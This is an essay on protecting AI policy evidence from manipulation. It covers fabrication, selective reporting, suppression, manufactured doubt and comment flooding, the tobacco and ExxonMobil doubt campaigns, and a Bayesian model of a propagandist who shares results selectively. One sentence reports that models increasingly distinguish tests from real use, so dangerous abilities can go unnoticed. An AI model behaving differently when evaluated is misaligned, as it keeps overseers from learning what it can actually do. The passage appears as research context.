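# Protecting the evidence behind AI policy from manipulation

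## What AI policy counts as evidence and how it can be corrupted

AI policy consists of the laws, regulations and official guidance through which governments try to shape how companies build artificial intelligence systems and how people use them. Much of it depends on questions of fact, such as whether a chatbot could help a novice make a pathogen, or whether a licensing rule would drive small firms out of business. To answer such questions, legislators rely on studies, test results, records and submissions that other people have produced, which make up the evidence base for their decisions.

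People who want a particular decision from a policymaker can argue for it openly. They can also tamper with the evidence, so that she reaches the decision they want even when she reasons carefully and honestly. Companies have done this in other fields, especially on tobacco and climate change.

What counts as evidence varies by field. In health policy it usually means randomised trials or observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. For AI, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) defined evidence broadly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They judged the science of testing AI too immature for medicine's rules of evidence, and they counted historical comparison, modelling and simulation alongside observed harm. They point out that we can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode. That is surely right, but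 a broad definition also admits material of very uneven quality and gives officials no single test for rejecting the bad material.

### The four inputs

Most of what reaches policymakers falls under four headings: capability and safety claims, incident data, commissioned studies and public comments.

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can or cannot do, usually backed by a test score. A safety claim is a statement about the harm it will not do. Developers make most of these claims, often in a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. The claims quickly make their way into policy. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. When Bommasani and colleagues set out what had changed since the veto, much of their evidence on dangerous capabilities came from the companies.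 OpenAI had reported medium risk for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous operation. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. These reports may well be accurate. Outside researchers can test a released model, and some developers let a third-party evaluator, meaning a body outside the company, test one before release, but the developer decides what both can see.

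An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Victims, journalists, campaign groups and academics bring many incidents to light, and databases such as the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collect them. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using these records to show regulators which harms their existing powers already cover and where the law has gaps. Outsiders can often confirm that a harm took place, such as someone losing money to a scam that used a cloned voice, but they would need the company's logs to learn how often the same model had failed in the same way before.

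Commissioned studies are those that a government, company or campaign requests or pays for. Newsom, for example, asked three academic leaders for the California report in the month of the veto. The final version appeared in June 2025, after outside experts and others had commented on a March draft. It gave state officials principles for new laws, including protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms. Anyone can check the report's reasoning and follow its references, but outsiders can't check the underlying company test results in the same way. When a comment to an agency cites a study that cites a system card, an error in the system card can affect both the study and the comment.

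Public comments come from anyone who chooses to write. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to invite comments on most new federal rules, a procedure called notice and comment. *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the steps. The agency publishes the proposed rule's terms and legal authority in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes comments, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through Regulations.gov, where they join the docket, the proposal's public file. The agency must review the comments before it publishes the final rule, along with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments. Guidance documents, rules about grants and contracts, and military matters are exempt, and an agency can skip the procedure where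 it would be impracticable or against the public interest. A court can strike down a rule that the agency adopted arbitrarily or without following the procedure.

Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives) entitles interested persons to submit "written data, views, or arguments" and obliges the agency to consider "the relevant matter presented". Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer comments as federal officials, stress in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the act does not require agencies to weigh volume. The press does weigh it, though, and the published count was easy to distort. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, showed that until September 2026 a single filer could add up to 999,999 to the tally. Reporters credited one proposal on federal grants with 500,000 comments when the true number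 was about 164,000.

Agency staff can check the argument of a comment by looking up what it cites, if it cites anything. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a quantitative study of the evidence that commenters bring to US federal policymakers on AI, found that business commenters cited less evidence of every type and relied mostly on websites. Industry may have less need to make its case in a docket, since the study also notes its enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Establishing that the person named on a comment actually wrote it is much harder for staff than checking its citations.

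### Five forms of corruption

Researchers have catalogued how corporations try to influence science. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 sources and found eight corporate sectors that had done so repeatedly. The methods listed in *Corporate Political Activity* range from hiding a single result to commissioning a whole parallel literature. Most manipulation of the inputs to AI policy takes one of five forms, any of which could also be used by a ministry, a campaign group or a researcher trying to advance their career.

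*Fabrication* means presenting invented data, events, sources or people as real. The best-known suspected case in AI is a 2024 paper by an MIT doctoral student on AI and scientific discovery. After a confidential review, MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). MIT had "no confidence in the veracity of the research", according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, which also records that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service had referred to the paper.

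*Selective reporting* means publicising only the genuine results that favour one side. If a model passes seven of ten safety tests, for example, its developer might publish only the seven passes, while a campaign group might circulate only the three failures. Every published statement can be true, so the practice is hard to catch by checking statements individually.

*Suppression* means keeping evidence from coming to light, as when a company shelves an internal study that found harm to its users. It also covers stopping other people's research. The standard terms of service of many leading AI developers are an ambiguous case. Researchers often have to bypass a model's safeguards to measure how easily someone could misuse it, and the terms forbid this. The developers may not have meant to block research, but a researcher who breaks the terms risks a ban or a lawsuit.

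*Manufactured doubt* is a deliberate effort to delay action by making a well-supported finding look unsettled, as tobacco companies did with the harms of smoking. *Corporate Political Activity* lists typical tactics, including holding unwelcome research to standards of proof that no study could meet and exaggerating how much researchers disagree.

*Flooding* means submitting so much material that officials cannot find the substance in it or mistake the quantity for public support. In 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 messages against a plan to put fees on gas heaters, all sent through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that the agency's security team wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Five answered, and three said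 they had never heard of the messages. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the messages were false, and the agency drew no definitive conclusion. The board rejected the plan by seven votes to five. It is also unclear whether the messages decided the vote, because nearly 40 local governments and the region's gas company opposed the plan too, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it.

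In all five cases, somebody intends to give the official a false picture of the facts or of who believes them. An honest mistake lacks that intention. On 10 April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained sources that did not exist. In his statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) reprints in full, he said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reported that he called it "a major embarrassment". So far as anyone knows, nobody was trying to deceive, but the harm to a reader who relied on the references would have been the same. Routine checking catches made-up sources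 whatever the motive, so intent matters less for detection than for deciding what should happen to the people responsible.

Open advocacy is another exception. A trade association that files a one-sided comment under its own name has picked its evidence, but readers know whose comment it is, can discount it, and can look for the other side's reply. The same selection in a supposedly neutral review would deceive them. Readers therefore need to know who is behind a document, and in technology research they often can't tell. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes lenient norms on disclosing industry funding. The Los Angeles campaign is harder to classify. A public affairs consultant took credit for it and defended it as a way of helping residents speak up, which would be ordinary advocacy if the residents had known. He did not answer questions about who had paid.

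Companies' motives are hard for outsiders to establish, and writers on AI differ in how much they presume. Bommasani and colleagues draw lessons from the oil and tobacco companies but decline to attribute the same motives to AI developers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* goes further, arguing that industry manipulation of research on information technology is already well underway.

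### Why AI is a hard case

Older policy fields have ways to certify evidence, by deciding whether a given study is credible, and to synthesise it, by weighing studies that conflict. Medicine has formal systems such as GRADE, which rates how much confidence a body of evidence deserves, and fields without such systems rely on peer review. AI has little of either, so the first International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment requested by governments and published in 2025, had to improvise. It included work that had not been peer-reviewed and judged sources by their originality, their impact and how openly they described their methods, their limitations and opposing views.

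Credible evidence can be useless to a policymaker if it does not bear on a choice she has to make. For example, a test may show convincingly that a model can explain how to culture a bacterium, but she needs to know the marginal risk, which is the danger the model adds to what search engines and textbooks already allow. A true result about total risk can mislead her if someone presents it as marginal risk.

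The sorting is harder still in AI, partly because developers hold most of the data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders commonly don't know what data a company trained on, what safety problems came up during development, or how the model did on internal tests. Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this private, such as trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide bad practice. In most sciences a sceptic could repeat the work, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Their in-house researchers have no obligation to share what they find, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

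Speed is also a problem, because the best systems improve from month to month, while peer review is slow and a major law takes years. The California report had to revise its account of weapons risk between its March draft and its June final version because the evidence had grown. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* found that commenters on US rules cite the newest relevant research whether or not a journal has published it. This is a sensible response, but it gives up a filter, though an imperfect one, and the MIT paper reached official readers as a preprint before any journal had accepted it.

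Tests of AI systems are unreliable in both directions. Bengio and colleagues report that scores on standard tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, partly because models can use shortcuts to reach right answers. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. An interested party can therefore find a legitimate technical reason to dismiss almost any result it dislikes.

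### False alarm and false doubt

AI policymakers often have to decide before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious damage.

The dilemma would exist even if everyone were honest, but manipulation makes it worse by pushing her towards one of two errors. She can act on a false alarm, imposing a rule against a danger that is absent or much smaller than it looks, or she can wait because of a false doubt when the evidence already justifies action. Any of the five forms can cause either error. Someone could invent an incident to frighten her or a productivity gain to reassure her, and a campaign group could bury a reassuring result just as a company could bury a worrying one.

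A policymaker can be manipulated whether she habitually waits for proof or habitually acts on warnings. If she insists on conclusive proof, she is in effect choosing to wait, and anyone who profits from delay need only keep the question open. People disagree about whether calls for "evidence-based AI policy" sometimes have this effect, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) is part of that debate. If she acts on any plausible warning, whoever tells the most frightening story can influence her decisions.

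One partial remedy, familiar from fiscal and climate policy, is to agree in advance which findings will trigger which measures. People who disagree about how likely a danger is can still agree on what to do if a given test shows it, and nobody can quietly raise the standard of proof once the result is in. The drawback is that policy then depends heavily on that one test, so it matters more who runs it and who gets to see the result.

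## How tobacco and fossil-fuel companies manufactured doubt

Cigarette makers and oil companies each told the public that the research was unfinished after it had gone against them. Anyone can now read many of their internal documents, so courts and historians can compare what executives and scientists told one another with what the companies told everyone else. Few other cases of manufactured doubt have such direct evidence, which is why people arguing about AI often cite these two.

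### The tobacco campaign

By the early 1950s several teams had linked smoking to lung cancer, among them Richard Doll's in Britain and Ernst Wynder's in the United States. In December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York with John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt. Early in 1954 the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised in newspaper advertisements to fund research on smoking and health. The committee also sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet of views from scientists who doubted the link with cancer.

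The scheme depended on grants to real scientists. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the companies backed research organisations that would call for more studies, even as research they paid for privately confirmed the harm. In 1954 some of the doubt was honest, because the statistical tools for inferring a cause from such studies were still new. Doubt became much harder to defend after 1964, when the Surgeon General, the US government's chief spokesman on public health, formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The companies then lobbied successfully to keep the first warning label, in 1966, to a single line, and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack.

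In a 1969 memo, an executive at Brown & Williamson, a major tobacco company, wrote that "doubt is our product" because it was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The executive was treating the medical evidence as a competing product, which is hard to read as innocent.

*United States v. Philip Morris* provides better evidence about the industry than one company's memo. In this civil racketeering case, the federal government and the main manufacturers fought over the documents at trial. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that over more than 50 years the defendants had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She also found that they had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep smokers addicted. According to her finding 4034,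 reproduced on the blog Blackstone Today (2009), they wanted to maintain their public positions, protect themselves from lawsuits and avoid regulation. Kessler rejected the companies' argument that their 1954 pledges were true when they made them and that they had kept them for decades, but she cleared the smallest defendant, the Liggett Group.

### The climate campaign

Exxon began by doing climate research itself. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) traces the company's part in the climate debate through its own documents. In 1978 an Exxon scientist, James Black, showed the management committee a graph of the warming expected if carbon dioxide in the air doubled by 2050. An internal study the next year reported that, under the "most widely held theory", existing trends in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects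 before the year 2050". It also noted that climate models were very uncertain, which was true at the time.

From about 1979 to 1982, Exxon ran three major research projects on the greenhouse effect. Its managers also saw that the research could improve the company's reputation, and a 1978 memo mentions its "great public relations value". In 1980 they drew up a communications plan on carbon dioxide for opinion leaders who were not scientists. They cut the major projects in the early 1980s but kept the plan, and by 1988–89 its aims included emphasizing "the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

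Mobil, a separate company until it merged with Exxon in 1999, bought an advertorial, an advertisement written in the style of an editorial, on the opinion page of *The New York Times* every Thursday from 1972. It also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against binding cuts in emissions. In 1995 Mobil helped write the coalition's primer on climate science, which rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. Two years later, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, Mobil told *Times* readers, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play."

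In 1998 a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, drafted a communications plan. The plan defined victory as average citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. The press obtained the draft within weeks.

Some advertorials used genuine data. In 2000 ExxonMobil ran one called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past sea temperatures that the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin had published in a leading journal. The data were correct but covered only the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic, and Keigwin called this use of them "very misleading".

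### Comparing the memos with the advertisements

ExxonMobil accused journalists of picking quotations that made it look bad. To avoid selective quotation, Supran and Oreskes coded a collection of 187 documents: the internal papers behind the allegations, the publications that the company had offered in its defence, other company publications they found, and 36 *Times* advertorials. For each document, they recorded whether its writers accepted or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it was solvable. One of them coded everything, and both separately coded a random sample of 36 documents, agreeing at least 89% of the time on each question.

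They also allowed for honest uncertainty, treating doubt that the world was warming as reasonable up to 1990 and doubt about the human cause as reasonable up to 1995. Those are the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, first reached each conclusion.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position on whether warming is real and human-caused | Share of those that accepted it |
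|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

The company cast doubt in 81% of the advertorials that took a position. The advertorials also had a much wider reach, appearing in a newspaper with millions of readers, while the company's peer-reviewed papers had a median of 21 citations each.

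The internal papers are the weakest part of this comparison. All but two date from before the 1990 IPCC report, and the result depends on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, only 3 of the 18 papers that took a position accept human-caused warming outright, while 11 are mixed and 4 doubtful. The contrast between the peer-reviewed papers and the advertorials is better supported, because the company published both in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and they contradicted each other within the same year.

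In 2015, ExxonMobil responded to the journalists by rejecting any suggestion that it had suppressed climate research. It listed more than 50 peer-reviewed papers and invited people to read the documents and make up their own minds. Supran and Oreskes agreed that the company had not suppressed research and concluded that it had contributed to climate science. But they accused it of misleading people who don't read journals.

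ExxonMobil vice president Vijay Swarup (2020) published the company's formal rebuttal, *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. He alleged "at least two methodological flaws", as InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported. He objected that the historians had looked at less than 3% of the available advertorials and had blurred the line between two separate companies.

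The 3% objection is weak because most of the advertorials had nothing to do with climate. Supran and Oreskes nevertheless searched again and checked 1,448 advertisements. They found 39 from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, and 28 of these (72%) cast doubt on it (Supran and Oreskes, 2020, *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*). Over the whole period from 1972 to 2009, only about half of the advertorials that took a position cast doubt, because most of those after 2004 accepted human-caused warming, though nearly always by implication.

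The objection about the merger is stronger. Before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, the climate advertorials in the collection were Mobil's and the internal memos were mostly Exxon's, so some of the gap was between two firms rather than between one firm's private and public views. In response, the historians counted the merged company's own advertorials from 2000 to 2004 and found that 12 of the 16 that took a position cast doubt. Their *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) also describes a 1983 Mobil status report, which warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt Arctic ice and flood coastal cities but noted considerable scientific uncertainty. Sixteen advertorials is a small number, but I think the objection is essentially answered, since neither company was ignorant of the science.

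Both sides had interests to declare. Swarup relied on a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a communication scholar. He said ExxonMobil had requested the review, but not that the company had paid her for it or that she had written it for the company's defence against lawsuits. Supran and Oreskes emphasise this, but a paid critic can still be right. The Rockefeller Family Fund partly funded the historians' 2017 study, and both have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies. They disclosed this and published how they coded each document, so a sceptic can recheck their work.

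### How accurate Exxon's projections were

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) found 16 forecasts of global temperature in 12 of the company's internal and peer-reviewed documents from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had modelled 12 of the forecasts, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research. The team compared the temperature trend in each forecast with the trend that followed, and counted the forecast as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error.

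Ten of Exxon's 16 forecasts passed the simple comparison of temperature over time. Several of the 16 were high and low versions of the same projection, and when the team grouped these together, 10 of 12 passed. Those two counts give the study's headline range of 63% to 83%. Bommasani and colleagues misstate this range when they write that Exxon modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy", since it is the share of forecasts that passed, not how close they came.

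Forecasts with wide error bars could meet the pass mark somewhat more easily, so the team also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and zero is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. Exxon's forecasts averaged 67%. Those that the climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the scenario. Exxon's average forecast was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as that of academic and government scientists.

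The company's chief executives, however, dismissed climate models. Fortune (2023) quotes Lee Raymond saying in 1999 that climate projections were based on "completely unproven climate models", and his successor calling the models "not competent" in 2013. ExxonMobil's spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied to the study that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that people who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong in their conclusions. His account of the research matches the study's finding that Exxon's forecasts were about as good as everyone else's, but it doesn't explain the executives' remarks.

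### What the two campaigns had in common

Both industries knew more in private than they admitted in public, and both paid for science that might help them. By the 1970s tobacco companies were covertly funding social scientists to stir up controversy about the benefits of smoking, according to *From the tobacco industry's uses of science for public relations purposes*. ExxonMobil helped to fund a 2005 paper that questioned whether carbon dioxide was driving Arctic warming, and a 2007 paper that called alarm about polar bears premature. Such papers may have reflected sincere views, since a company that wants to spread doubt can fund researchers who already have doubts.

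Both industries also worked through other organisations. The tobacco companies used their research committee. Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, funded groups that cast doubt on climate science on its behalf, including the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for state legislators, and the National Black Chamber of Commerce. Readers had less reason to discount the argument when it came from these groups than when it came from an oil company.

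Calls for more research may have been the companies' most useful tactic, because they sound responsible and no science is ever complete. In a 1997 advertorial, Mobil proposed global research partnerships to work towards a consensus on climate, although the IPCC had published one two years earlier. Supran and Oreskes (2021) argue in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* that ExxonMobil's later messages also borrowed from tobacco propaganda by talking about climate "risk" and stressing consumer demand, which shifts responsibility onto customers.

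A court found that tobacco companies had suppressed and destroyed research, whereas Exxon's scientists published theirs. A rule forcing companies to disclose their studies would therefore have hurt the tobacco companies badly but had little effect on Exxon.

### How the documents came out

The tobacco companies kept their secrets for about four decades. In 1994 someone leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson, and in 1995 researchers published the first studies of internal industry documents. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* treats 1995 as the turning point in tobacco control. The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, which ended lawsuits by 52 states and territories against the four largest companies, forced the release of many more documents. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006), Kessler ordered the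 companies in 2006 to keep documents from smoking lawsuits public for another 15 years and disbanded several industry associations. She also ordered the companies to publish corrections. According to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*, appeals delayed the corrections until 2017 and 2018, more than 60 years after the pamphlet.

Journalists did similar work on climate. In 2015 InsideClimate News published Exxon memos dating back to the late 1970s, and Columbia University's journalism school and the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the company's record at about the same time. Researchers then found older papers from elsewhere in the industry, showing that the American Petroleum Institute had commissioned research on carbon dioxide in 1955 and that the physicist Edward Teller had warned it in person about warming in 1959.

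Exposure did not reliably end the conduct or the argument. The press obtained the 1998 plan almost immediately, but ExxonMobil was still casting doubt in its advertorials six years later. Damaging documents also do not guarantee that a lawsuit will succeed. New York State sued ExxonMobil over what it had told investors about climate risk, and the company won in 2019. By early 2023, dozens of other cities, counties and states were suing oil and gas companies.

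### How much delay the campaigns caused

The documents are good evidence of what the companies intended but poor evidence of how much their campaigns delayed government action. Measuring the delay would require knowing what governments would have done without the campaigns, and both industries had other sources of political strength. Tobacco brought in tax revenue and supported farmers in several states. On climate, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 for a resolution against any treaty that bound only rich countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Many senators would surely have voted that way whatever they thought of the science. But Mobil's advertorials that year made the economic argument alongside the scientific one, so even this vote does not cleanly separate the campaign's effect from that of other opposition to a treaty.

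Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment in which reading a real ExxonMobil advertorial changed how important people thought an issue was. That is some evidence that the advertisements influenced readers, but it doesn't show that they affected the law. Safety rules can also be slow without decades of concealed research. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, over the car industry's opposition. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. It is reasonable to think that the doubt campaigns delayed regulation by years, but any precise number is a guess.

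### The lessons California's advisers drew

Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the history of tobacco that companies should disclose their internal research on risk. They argue that disclosure is not enough, because the industry distorted public understanding even when good evidence was available, so they want independent bodies to verify what companies claim. They also stress timing, because the weak early federal warning label did lasting damage by overriding stronger measures that states were attempting.

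One argument is that openness would have served the companies too, because a firm that publishes its safety practices and lets others check them has less to fear from lawsuits. The 1998 settlement was expected to cost the tobacco companies $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. The argument is plausible for a careful company, but one whose main product is lethal when used as intended may well have gained more from decades of delay than it later paid.

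The report uses the oil industry's history to support its broad definition of evidence. Exxon's scientists used models to forecast warming well before anyone could clearly detect it in the temperature record, and their forecasts were broadly right. A government that had insisted on waiting for observed harm would have disregarded those forecasts. For AI, the report also recommends adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke a system into dangerous behaviour.

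The report's claim that outside assessment of the oil companies could have led to better climate policy is less convincing. Independent scientists were already making the same forecasts, and by 1995 the IPCC had endorsed their main conclusions, so policymakers had a second opinion. The case for outside checks is stronger for AI than for the tobacco and oil companies the report cites, because scientists could study smokers and the atmosphere without a company's permission.

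## How accurate studies mislead when someone selects them

The sea-temperature graph in ExxonMobil's "Unsettled Science" advertorial misled readers with correct data, and selected studies can mislead in the same way. Honest studies of a hard question disagree by chance, so someone who wants people to believe the wrong answer can usually find real research that supports it.

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a mathematical model to find out how much damage selecting accurate studies can do. They wanted to separate the effect of the tobacco companies' use of science from other causes of slow regulation, such as the popularity of smoking among doctors and legislators.

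### The model

In the simulation, an old treatment, A, works half the time, and a new one, B, has a success rate of 0.5 + e, where e is a small number such as 0.05. The scientists know only that B is either better than A by e or worse by e. Each starts with a random credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that B is better. In every round, the scientists who favour B try it n times and share the results with some or all of their colleagues. The rest use A, which produces no evidence about B. A run ends when every scientist is more than 99% sure that B is better or when all of them use A.

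Policymakers run no tests themselves. They start out doubtful about B, with credences below 0.5, and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes on to the policymakers only those in which B did worse than A. The propagandist does not make up any results or influence the scientists. Weatherall and colleagues call this selective sharing.

Everyone revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how far to shift a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds. After a study with s successes and f failures,

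new odds on B = old odds × [(0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e)]^(s − f)

If B succeeds as often as it fails, the odds stay where they were.

### Forty studies, or ten of them

Suppose B works 55% of the time and 40 scientists each run ten trials. B should succeed in about 220 of the 400 trials and fail in about 180. A policymaker who starts at even odds multiplies them by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, once for each of the 40 surplus successes. She ends up with odds of about 3,000 to 1 in favour of B.

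In about 26% of ten-trial studies, though, B will succeed fewer than five times through bad luck alone. About ten of the 40 studies will therefore point the wrong way, and together they will typically show about 35 successes in 100 trials. If the policymaker sees only those ten, she will see 30 more failures than successes, which brings her odds to about 400 to 1 against B. The studies are all genuine and her arithmetic is correct, but she has treated ten studies that somebody chose as if they were a random ten.

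### The tug of war

Policymakers in the model usually hear from the scientists as well as the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues approximate the average change in a policymaker's credence over one round as

new credence in B = P × S × old credence in B

where S is the pull of the scientists and P the pull of the propagandist. If c is her old credence, r the share of scientists who are testing B and k the number she listens to, then

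S = [1 / (c + (1 − c)x)]^(rk), with x = [(1 − 2e) / (1 + 2e)]^(2ne)

Here x is how probable an average study would be if B were worse, relative to its probability if B were better. It is always below 1, so S is always above 1. The propagandist's term has the same form:

P = [1 / (c + (1 − c)y)]^(rz), with y = [(1 − 2e) / (1 + 2e)]^(2m − n)

Here z is the number of misleading studies the scientists would produce in a round if they all tested B, and m is the average number of successes in such a study. Since m is less than half of n, the exponent is negative, so y is greater than 1 and P is less than 1. The policymaker drifts towards the truth if P × S is above 1 and away from it if the product is below 1.

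The example shows how hard the propagandist can pull. Once all the scientists are testing B, each one she listens to supplies, on average, one surplus success per round. The propagandist can collect misleading studies worth about 0.79 surplus failures for every scientist in the field, whether or not she listens to that scientist. She therefore has to hear directly from about 79% of the field before the truth starts to win. Larger studies change the picture completely:

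| Trials per study | Studies that point the wrong way | Share of the field she must hear from for the truth to win |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 79% |
| 100 | 13% | 8% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

### What helps and hurts the propagandist

Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of settings, with 4 to 50 scientists and up to 1,000 trials per study. They left out the runs in which the scientists settled on the wrong answer, which were never more than a tenth of the runs. In many of the remaining runs, the scientists became nearly certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

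The propagandist does worse when the effect is large. If B worked 70% of the time, only about 5% of ten-trial studies would mislead. He also does worse when studies are large, although a misleading study of 100 trials is more convincing than one of ten. When the effect is very small, though, making tiny studies somewhat larger can help him, mainly because fewer end in a tie.

Having more scientists in a field does not necessarily help a policymaker. If she has time to hear from only five, she still hears from five when the field grows from 20 to 50, while the propagandist has more misleading studies to choose from.

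A longer scientific debate favours whichever side is winning. When the studies and the effect are small, it gives the propagandist more rounds to sway policymakers, who therefore do better if the scientists agree quickly. When both are large, policymakers do better if the debate lasts. The small-study result conflicts with earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who found that scientists often get closer to the truth when they share less and disagree for longer. A longer debate may therefore help the scientists but harm a public that a propagandist is also trying to reach.

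In a second version of the model, the propagandist runs his own experiments honestly but publishes only those that favour A. Weatherall and colleagues call this biased production. His best strategy is always to divide his trials into the smallest studies possible. If he ran one large study of 1,000 trials, it would almost certainly favour B and leave him nothing to publish. He could instead run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so in which B failed. A developer that tests many variants of a model and announces only the best score is doing something similar.

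Biased production is often less effective than selective sharing, especially when the field is large and the question is hard. It also costs more, and readers may discount a study once they learn who paid for it. Outright fraud adds further risk for little gain.

### Balanced journalism

Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way, and the tobacco industry used the doctrine to press for coverage of research that suited it.

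Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who is the policymakers' only source of information. In each round, this journalist reports one result for B and one for A. The policymakers' beliefs were never more accurate than with a journalist who reported two random results or all of them, and were often much less accurate. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but far more slowly.

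People shown equal numbers of studies favouring each side still move towards B, because B is better and the studies that favour it tend to favour it by more. In the ten-trial example, an average balanced pair multiplies the odds that B is better by about 1.1, while two random studies multiply them by about 1.5. People shown balanced pairs therefore need almost four times as many reports to become as confident as people shown random studies.

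Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall (2023), in *The Best Paper You'll Read Today*, found a partial exception. Their readers try to learn how severe some kind of event usually is, such as a hurricane season. The balanced journalist pairs each report of an event above the level people consider normal with a report of one below it. If hurricanes have become worse, this leads readers to overestimate how common mild seasons are. But when journalists also exaggerate or report only extreme events, balance can bring readers' beliefs closer to the truth.

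### Exaggerating a risk

The mathematics is the same whichever side the propagandist is on. Suppose that half of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task unaided, and that a chatbot's unreliable advice reduces this to 45%. If 40 teams each tested ten novices with the chatbot, about ten teams would find by chance that more than half succeeded. A campaign group that circulated only those ten studies could lead an official to believe, at odds of 400 to 1, that the chatbot makes people more dangerous.

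Such a group might also get help that a company playing down a risk would not, because journalists like striking results. In a model by Mohseni and colleagues, readers who hear only about extreme events form a more extreme picture than the facts support. Weatherall and colleagues modeled a journalist who reports only surprising studies, and in some settings the policymakers accepted the wrong theory. They judged the result ambiguous because it depended heavily on the size of the studies.

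### How much depends on the assumptions

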